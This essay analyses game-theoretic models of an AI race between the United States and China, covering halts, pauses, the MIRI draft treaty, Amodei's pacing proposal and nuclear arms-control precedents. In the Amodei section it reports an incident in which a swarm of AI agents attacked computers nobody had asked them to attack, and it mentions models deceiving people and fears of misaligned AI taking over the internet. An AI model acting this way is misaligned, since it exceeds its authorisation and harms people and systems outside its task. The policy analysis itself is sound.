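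In Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing companies, racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, but lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either can be an equilibrium, which makes the situation closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

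Suppose racing together would raise both companies' profits by 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half of full speed. Pacing then gives up 5 percentage points of growth a year, so under their condition, two companies level with safety do better by pacing if the race carries a risk equivalent to more than 5 percent a year. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because the companies don't have to slow down as much. In the earlier case, by contrast, safer AI made a leader refuse a complete halt.

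A halt could also be worth more than zero to the leader if it froze the leader's advantage instead of cancelling it. Gan assumes a pause preserves each country's share of strategic control, so the leader gains more from a pause as its share grows. The follower then becomes the problem, because the pause locks it into a smaller share, while a successful secret breakout would still win it everything.

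In Gan's main example, growing computing power leaves less and less time to respond to a breakout, until the burden of the monitoring needed to deter one outweighs the benefit of the pause. If the countries expect equal shares of control, a three-year pause can hold until month 18.9. If the leader expects a 60 percent share, it can hold only until month 2.9. The dates depend on illustrative payoffs, but they show that a large lead can undermine a deal. The leader may reject a halt that cancels its lead, and the follower has more reason to cheat on one that preserves it.

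### Other dangers of a race

In the post's game, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, because it either defeats any later system or prevents anyone from building one. If the loser's AI can also escape control, two racers create more danger than one. If each project has an independent chance of causing catastrophe, the refusal threshold for a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning falls to about 3.2 percent per project, provided the follower would race too. If the risk per project is above 16.7 percent, the leader would stay out even if the follower raced. According to the author's reply to a comment on the post, a joint halt can then become the only equilibrium.

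But the follower's fear may make the leader less willing to halt. If each project has an 8 percent chance of causing catastrophe, a follower with a 20 percent chance of winning would rather stand aside (−16.4) than race and add to the risk (−18.9). A leader that expects the follower to stand aside refuses the halt, because it can race alone and gain 2. A leader that expects the follower to race regardless prefers the halt, because a mutual race would give it −8.7. The follower therefore has a reason to appear less frightened than it is.

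The game also leaves out war, one of the three dangers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Rendall and colleagues argue that because AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, each side may judge the balance of power differently, so both could enter a war expecting to win. A 10 percent chance of a war that lowered the leader's payoff by 30 would take 3 off the value of racing and lower the refusal threshold from 6.25 percent to about 3.1 percent. An official who puts the danger of losing control at 5 percent would then want the halt. One who puts it at zero would still refuse, because the race would still be worth 3 to her. She would want the halt only if she put the chance of such a war above 20 percent.

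RAND has also published *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, as well as repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Finally, he adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time, including misalignment, misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

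This supports the view that shared danger can make rivals cooperate, but it is less informative about a leader that refuses, because a game that starts as a prisoner's dilemma assumes both sides would accept a reliable deal. The cooperation he describes also supports nonproliferation, and two powers could agree to keep AGI from everyone else while still developing it themselves.

### A leader's own life and office

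A leader may not value the outcomes as the country does. If a president expected voters to punish him for a halt, that would raise both thresholds, just as lost growth does.

A leader's lifespan could matter more. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. It finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people already alive count. An elderly leader might see a 40 percent chance of dying during a ten-year halt and expect a controlled superintelligence to keep him alive. If he cared only about his own survival and thought the halt would make AI perfectly safe, he would still prefer to go ahead at any risk below 40 percent. With a cheating threshold of 10 percent, his country would be better off halting at risks between 10 and 40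 percent.

It is uncertain whether real leaders consider life extension in these decisions. Replying to a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the author said that most government decision-makers do not, though the heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected governments to start considering it at about the time they took existential risk seriously, because both are fairly obvious consequences of superintelligence. If so, leaders who began to take the risk of catastrophe seriously would also gain a personal reason to accept it.

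## How the form of a limit changes what the leader gives up

A leader that refuses a halt may still accept a limit that leaves it likely to win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not undergone peer review, even find that the leader is readier to pause than the follower. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. The result depends on five quantities:

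- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be larger than that.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how easily luck can overcome the gap.
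- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, a 15 percent risk that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts.

They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ affects only which state wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains as much as if its capability had risen by 1 − s, or 0.15. Write L for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B for (1 − s)/σ. If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

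C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

If its rival races, it does at least as well by pausing when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

The leader has the smaller chance of losing, so it needs less fear of catastrophe to pause. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds are:

| | Leader pauses if C is at least | Follower pauses if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| **States level, rival pauses** | 1.59 | 1.59 |
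| **States level, rival races** | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| **Gap of 0.2, rival pauses** | any value | 3.56 |
| **Gap of 0.2, rival races** | 1.35 | 16.4 |

At a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states pause. Racing alone would raise that to 97 percent, but with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it won. Even if catastrophe were no worse than losing (C = 0), racing would be worth only 0.97 × 0.85, or about 0.83, against 0.88 for pausing. The follower has a 12 percent chance if both pause and a 38 percent chance if it races alone. With so little to lose by racing, only a much greater fear of catastrophe would deter it.

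Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". At a gap of 0.2, both states race when C is below 1.35 (Preemption), although the leader would pause if it could count on the follower to do the same. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it (Subversion). When C is above 3.56, both pause (Safe Harmony). The fourth world, Trust, is a stag hunt. States that are level are in it when C is between 1.59 and 8.86.

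Pausing is easier when the prize is smaller or luck matters more. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the threshold for evenly matched states with a pausing rival would fall from 1.59 to 0.81. Doubling σ to 0.2 would lower it to 0.76, because cutting corners would then have less effect on who wins.

### A pause that the leader can still win

This result, which seems to contradict the idea that the leader is the one unwilling to stop, depends on what Roussel and colleagues count as a pause. They describe it as a temporary halt, but in their formulas two pausing states continue to compete, and one of them still builds superintelligence. The leader wins with the same 88 percent probability as in a mutual race, but without the 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states therefore always prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. As in the RAND model, deadlock can't occur.

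A larger lead makes the leader more willing to accept the pause in the model by Roussel and colleagues, but less willing to accept a halt that takes away the prize. Suppose such a halt is worth 0.5 to each state, halfway between winning and losing, as in the forum post's game. Here too, states that are level never refuse the halt. But at a gap of 0.2, a mutual race is worth 0.75 − 0.15C to the leader, which is more than the halt is worth until C reaches 1.66.

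The two kinds of limit also tempt different states to cheat. If a state that secretly races during a real halt is certain to win, the thresholds at a gap of 0.2 are:

| | Both develop at maximum safety | Both halt and nobody wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader refuses** | never | if C is below 1.66 |
| **Leader would cheat** | never | if C is below 2.33 |
| **Follower refuses** | never | never |
| **Follower would cheat** | if C is below 3.56 | if C is below 2.33 |

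A leader that puts C at 1 would therefore accept and keep a safety agreement but refuse to halt. An American official could sincerely support strict safety rules for both countries and oppose a moratorium without contradiction. Development at maximum safety is an idealisation, though, because no known rule removes all the danger while leaving the competition in place. If the only way to avoid the danger is to stop building, the leader does not have the option described in the left-hand column.

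### What happens to a six-month lead

Real proposals differ in what they would do to the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both states are advancing at the same pace. Four kinds of limit would then have these effects:

| Limit on both states | The six-month lead | The prize |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety rule:** two months of tests before deploying AGI | stays at six months | arrives two months later |
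| **Speed limit:** half the present pace | becomes twelve months | takes twice as long to reach |
| **Freeze:** no further progress | stays, but the leader cannot extend it | out of reach while the freeze lasts |
| **Capability ceiling:** three months above the leader's level | disappears after nine months | out of reach if AGI lies above the ceiling |

A safety rule comes closest to the pause that Roussel and colleagues model. The leader could still lose its advantage under such a rule if the follower can copy its solution. For example, the leader might build AGI and then need eight months to learn how to control it. A follower that builds AGI six months after the leader and copies the method in two months would be ready at the same time.

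A speed limit lengthens the lead only if it applies to both states, because the follower then has the same distance to cover at half the speed. If the limit covered only the most advanced systems in the world, the leader would slow down while the follower kept its present pace and caught up in a year.

If a ceiling is three months of progress above the leader and nine months above the follower, the leader has to stop after three months and the follower catches up six months later. A ceiling at the leader's present level would erase the lead in six months. The leader could lose much more than six months of progress if the ceiling lay just below the point where AI takes over AI research.

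A freeze leaves the follower behind, much as a ban on nuclear tests can suit the state that has already done the most testing. The difference between a freeze and a ceiling matters most when the limit ends. The leader in the earlier example has an 80 percent chance of winning, and values victory at 10, defeat at −10 and catastrophe at −90. At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the race is worth 1.2 to it. If a limit lasts until researchers have removed the danger, and the race then resumes, the leader still has its 80 percent chance after a freeze, worth 6, but only even odds after a ceiling that has erased its lead, worth 0. The leader should therefore accept the freeze and refuse the ceiling, even though it fears losing control equally in both cases.

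The leader would even keep its promise under the freeze, since waiting is worth 6 to it and racing alone would be worth 5. The follower would prefer the freeze (−6) to the race (−10.2), but it would gain far more by cheating than by complying, as it would in Gan's model of a pause that preserves the lead.

These figures assume that the leader loses nothing by waiting and that researchers succeed. If the delay lowered the leader's payoff by 2, the freeze would be worth only 4, and cheating would tempt the leader too. If researchers only reduced the danger, they would have to cut it from 5 percent to below about 2.9 percent for the leader to prefer the freeze to racing at once. A leader that doubts safety research can progress during a halt may therefore reject a freeze as well.

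### A full halt: the MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal for a full halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff want to postpone superintelligence, for decades if necessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the individual calculations that chips perform), about a third of the number already used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model.

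Companies could keep running larger models trained before the agreement, but could add only 10²³ operations of further training to them. A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Governments would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities open to inspection.

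A cap on computation alone would not stop progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a training run at the cap could reach a level that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. Its aim is to stop development before AI can automate AI research.

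Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". At first the agreement would look more like a freeze, because American companies would keep their best models and China could not legally use enough computation to train equivalents by present methods. But the United States would lose the means of staying ahead. On their assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned level of computation. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach it in under three hours, so most of its capacity would be useless for training new models.

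The draft would also weaken American control over chips. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, so China could buy chips that Washington now restricts, though only for monitored facilities. Washington could still block transfers of chipmaking machines, because they would need the consent of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. The council would also have to agree to any lasting increase in the training limit, so the United States could not resume frontier development without China's consent unless it left the agreement.

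Inspection could also harm the leader more than the follower, because the side with better methods has more to lose from a leak. Developers would have to show inspectors their training code and data for monitored runs, and the treaty's technical body would share information about those runs with both governments. The draft restricts copying and disclosure, but information could still leak.

The length of the halt also matters, because AI chips typically last only a few years and researchers move on or retire. A one-year freeze might preserve most of a six-month lead, but after twenty years it would be hard to say what the lead consisted of. For a state that expects AGI soon, the MIRI draft would probably act more like a ceiling that erases the lead.

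A lead in chips might last longer, because the draft treaty would leave them in place. Scher and colleagues accept that a country could use these chips to break out quickly. If the United States still had more of them, it would be better placed to win a race that followed the treaty's collapse. That would make the draft easier to defend in Washington but harder to defend in Beijing. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could make a breakout take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues reject this because it would also sacrifice the benefits of existing AI.

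Scher and colleagues argue that the leader should accept these losses because a 10 percent chance of human extinction is too high and the lead provides little safety by itself. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A leader with the values used above would accept a halt if it estimated the danger at 10 percent, but not at 2 percent. Scher and colleagues say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would require the leader to give up much less.

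### The size of the lead, and who knows it

If an agreement fails and the race resumes, the lead that remains affects how carefully the states develop AI. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

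When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it slightly less than a 20 percent chance of success. If the follower stays behind, the leader has a 40 percent chance of success, which the follower values half as much as its own. Staying behind is therefore worth 0.2 to the follower, so it has no reason to cut further. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would reduce the chance of disaster from 60 percent to 20 percent. With no lead, neither team takes any precautions.

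If a ceiling that erases the lead collapsed, it could therefore leave the states in a more dangerous race than the one they had stopped. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, gives some support for this. In that model, when rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. This is a problem for negotiators, because a narrow lead makes the leader more willing to halt but also makes a failed halt more dangerous.

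Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowledge can increase the danger. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team can gain by abandoning safety. The formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, a 33 percent chance if each knows only its own, and a 42 percent chance if each knows both. Teams that discover they are close in capability have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. At lower enmity, knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own.

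In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to this model, so the better performer does not always win. They find that shared knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small differences in performance have a large effect on who wins. In their main simulation, this threshold is where a performance advantage of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. When luck matters more than that, shared knowledge makes the race safer, because a state that knows it is far behind gains little by taking risks.

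Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of how secrecy can lead to a race. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. But the United States kept building after it learned of its lead in 1961, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

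Inspections under an AI treaty would reveal how far apart the two states were. Knowing that the gap was wide might calm the race. But if the states were close, and each thought a small advantage would decide everything, that knowledge could give both a reason to hurry as soon as the treaty looked likely to fail. The risk is greatest under a ceiling, since the states would become level and each would know it.

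If the follower is far enough behind, the leader may not have to limit itself. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar exchange in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries such as Argentina and Brazil gave up a weapons race they had little hope of winning and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. If China is only six months behind, it has much less reason to accept those terms.

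## Using a lead to slow down without an agreement

A leader that cannot get an agreement, or doesn't want one, can still slow down by itself for as long as its lead lasts. If China is seven months behind, American companies could stop for a few months, use the time to make their systems safer, and still reach AGI first. On this view, fear of misalignment is a reason to get further ahead, because a state with a bigger lead can spend longer on safety before its rivals catch up.

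In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it to get safety right, as Rendall and colleagues quote him, by doing extra work on alignment when AI was rapidly improving itself. He thought Washington would also negotiate from a position of strength and could oversee an international safety regime. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to the idea of using a lead for safety, since a leader with a larger lead in that model takes more precautions.

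### A worked example in months

Suppose American officials estimate their lead over China at seven months. They think the estimate could be wrong by two months, so they subtract two. They also think spies could save China two months of work, so they subtract two more. That leaves three months to spend on safety.

American companies could use those months by halting for three months or by working at half speed for six, which would lose half a month of lead each month. Either way, they would reach any given level of capability three months later than otherwise, and China would be four months behind instead of seven.

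Keeping a fixed margin over rivals allows for small leaks, but the theft of a whole model could erase the lead overnight, and the leader would then have to speed up again at once or fall behind. A leader that expects theft has a reason to slow down early, because it may lose the lead if it waits, but a long slowdown also gives spies more time to steal the model.

The leader can use each month of its lead only once, so it also has to decide when to slow down. Aschenbrenner wanted to save the lead until AI was speeding up AI research. If AI made safety research ten times faster as well, three months would produce as much of it as thirty at the present pace. Waiting is risky because systems at that stage would be much harder to control, and officials might not recognise the right time to slow down until it had passed.

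Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much the leader fears losing control. Take the leader from the earlier game, with an 80 percent chance of winning and the same values for victory, defeat and catastrophe. If each side has an 8 percent chance of losing control should it win, the race is worth −1.7 to the leader. Suppose that using three months of its lead lowers its chance of winning to 70 percent and halves its own danger:

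| | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| **Race at full speed** | −1.7 |
| **Use three months, keep the safety methods secret** | −0.7 |
| **Use three months, and the follower adopts the methods too** | 0.2 |
| **Joint halt** | 0 |

The leader does better by slowing down than by racing, but if it keeps its methods secret, it would still prefer a joint halt. Sharing them helps the leader because the follower might win, and the leader would then have to live with the follower's AI. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing for this reason and compare it with the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

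With these numbers, the leader has to cut its own danger from 8 percent to below about 5.4 percent to justify a 10-point drop in its chance of winning. An official who puts both sides' danger below about 2.8 percent would refuse the trade even if it made American AI perfectly safe. So a large lead reduces how much a government gives up by being cautious, but a government that trusts its engineers will still not slow down.

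### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gives is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. An incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack also alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly misaligned, could take over the internet.

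He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these dangers. This is a reason to start using the lead earlier than Aschenbrenner proposed.

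Amodei calls his proposal "pacing", and says that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals.
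2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support for some of this. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) mentions a waiver from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors to make such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. According to the same article, Amodei describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

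Amodei believes even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He says coordinated pacing could provide that time without sacrificing the American lead. To protect that lead, he supports restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's.

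Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes the third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a demanding condition, because a company can think safe AI is possible and still be building it too fast to make it safe.

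The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. The two aims are compatible if China slows down as well, because a leader can match its follower's pace without losing any of its lead. If chip controls and better security cut Chinese progress to two-thirds of its present rate, American companies could slow to the same rate and stay seven months ahead. Work that would have taken them three years would take four and a half, and the added year and a half is within the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

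The article also uses the model by Roussel and colleagues to place Amodei's plan in the world they call Subversion, where the leader is careful and the follower races to overtake it. It argues that Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and that cutting the follower's chip supply will not end it. That is correct, but chip controls could still make Subversion much less dangerous for the leader. If they raised the capability gap in the earlier example from 0.2 to 0.4, the follower's chance of winning by racing alone would fall from 38 percent to about 8 percent. The follower would still race, and would have to fear catastrophe slightly more before it paused (C of at least 4.1 instead of 3.6), but the leader could be careful with much less risk of defeat.

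### Is the American lead long enough?

Estimates of the lead differ because they measure different things. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about 6 to 7 months behind at present, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow the United States so closely. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

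The United States leads China by more in computing power than in model intelligence. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* gives no estimate in months, but it also describes democracies as substantially ahead in computing power and Chinese companies as "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

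| What the estimate measures | Source | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Models, as things stand** | ChinaTalk | 6–7 months |
| **Models, as things stand** | Amodei, in Freedom Bunker | rarely more than 6–12 months |
| **Models, if China could not follow closely** | ChinaTalk | 13–14 months |
| **Computing power, late 2025** | Astral Codex Ten | 12–24 months |

If the lead is 6 to 7 months and officials keep the four-month margin from the earlier example, they can slow down by two or three months. That is enough time for longer tests of a new model or a period of work on security, but even the whole lead would not allow an extra year. The larger figures describe advantages that the United States might turn into a longer lead in models, but it has not done so yet.

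These numbers are also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently off target, and a company may have unreleased models. A cautious government can use the lowest credible estimate of its lead, but an error of three months would use up all the lead time it had set aside for slowing down.

How long the lead needs to be is just as disputed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. If he is right, the American lead is too short by any plausible estimate, and the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

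### Would China slow down too?

The worked example assumed that China keeps its present pace while American companies wait. ChinaTalk disputes this, arguing that much of China's progress depends on following American companies closely. Chinese companies can distil American models, copy proven American methods, and train on similar data more cheaply. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project also expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China, since the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

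If China progressed at only 60 percent of its present pace while the United States halted, a five-month halt would use up three months of the American lead. This benefit might take time to appear, however, because a Chinese company seven months behind could still learn from the best American models. The company would probably slow most as it caught up, when little of the lead remained.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts what companies use to build AI, for example by limiting computing power or the use of AI in AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up a large share of that power sets a country back less than one might expect. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as Astral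 Codex Ten estimates, giving up half of American computing power would set the United States back roughly four to seven months. Unless China slowed down as well, that would use up more than half of a seven-month lead.

In the other, companies keep developing but hold new models back for longer before release. ChinaTalk argues that this would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. Chinese companies learn from released American models, so if American companies held each model for six more months, Chinese companies would be learning from models about six months older. But as ChinaTalk acknowledges, capabilities would grow just as fast. The public would be safer from misuse of new models, but a company could still lose control of a model it was using privately to build the next one.

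### Would anyone spend the lead?

Anthropic provides the strongest evidence that some leaders will use a lead to slow down, though a leader can always find a reason to save it for later. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it had not made satisfactory progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

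A company acting alone can slow down only a little. If it is two months ahead of its American rivals, it risks losing to them long before it has used up the country's lead over China. The United States could use its national lead to slow down only if the companies agreed to do so or a law bound them all. Amodei's second step therefore matters more to the argument than his first, although independent evaluators would help to show whether the companies were keeping such an agreement.

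Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, less than a quarter of a year.

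Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would total 12 to 18 months, close to what he asks for and well beyond a seven-month lead. The real delay would be shorter because companies could keep using older models for the same research. Anthropic's 14 days are therefore weak evidence of what it would do under a law that also bound its rivals, but they show how little of its lead it will give up without one.

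A national slowdown would also need the US government's help. Aschenbrenner assumed that the government would regard a safety regime as an important goal, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would use a lead for safety. They write that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that in early 2025 it targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, including most of the government's AI staff. This is a serious objection to widening the lead first and deciding later how to use it, because the officials who control the lead by then may not be the ones who wanted it for safety.

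China may also doubt that the purpose is safety, because a rival that restricts its access to chips and promises to use the time well looks much like one trying to dominate it. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or to disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

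Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the leader was being cautious or making preparations, because satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing. China might be less alarmed as long as its own plans focus on using AI, but the leader could not count on that to last once the leader's AI was clearly improving itself.

Lifland would reverse the order of Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

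This would probably look less threatening than widening the lead first, but the talks would have a deadline. If China kept its present pace and the United States would not let its lead fall below four months, negotiators would have about three months before American companies started again. China could use the same three months to catch up, so it might prefer to let the talks drag on.

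## When leading powers limited their own weapons, and when they refused

Leading powers have several times had to decide whether to limit a weapon in which they were ahead, though no government has yet had to decide whether to give up AGI. After 1945 the United States turned down limits on hydrogen bombs, multiple warheads and missile defence. It accepted limits on nuclear tests and biological weapons, and it once offered to give up the atomic bomb on terms that the Soviet Union rejected. Each time, American leaders had some view of what the weapon was worth, how safe their lead was and what they had to fear. The same factors determine whether a leader accepts a halt in the models.

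### The offer to give up the atomic bomb

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine of them. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the country at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. It would have wide powers of inspection, and no great power could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

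Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project before the United States gave up its bombs. If the plan then collapsed, only American engineers would know how to build more. Five days after Baruch presented it, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Every country would renounce the bomb and destroy its stock within three months, though only the United States had any, and they would work out inspection afterwards.

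In July 1946, Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and showed no sign of stopping it. The two governments never agreed on who would take the first risk, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

American officials valued the bomb highly, and some were very confident of their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build one. The United States still offered to give up the bomb because officials feared a world in which several states had it. Nobody knows whether it would have done so, since the Soviet Union never accepted the offer.

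### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to consider whether to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. This weapon uses an atomic bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and a designer can keep adding it, so only the need to carry the bomb to its target limits the size of the explosion. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the commission's panel of scientists, expected the Super to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years.

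All eight members at the meeting opposed an all-out effort to develop a super bomb, but they disagreed about what the country should promise. Six of them, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment and wrote in a majority annex that the bomb "should never be produced". They addressed the argument that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, replying that an American programme would not deter it. They added that if the Soviet Union used the weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

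In a minority annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" and wanted the president to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country close to having the weapon would have to test it, and other countries could very probably detect the explosion. The whole panel agreed that only a real test could show whether a design worked. Fermi later testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

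The scientists' moral objection was that the weapon could serve only to kill civilians in vast numbers. Their strategic argument was that the country would lose little by coming second, which in the RAND model means a winner's advantage near zero. The same report recommended studying ways to produce more fissile material and intensifying work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they were not asking for general restraint. But they firmly opposed the Super itself. When a lawyer asked Oppenheimer at his 1954 security hearing whether the majority annex had opposed only a crash effort, he answered, "No. It opposed the program," according to the extracts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

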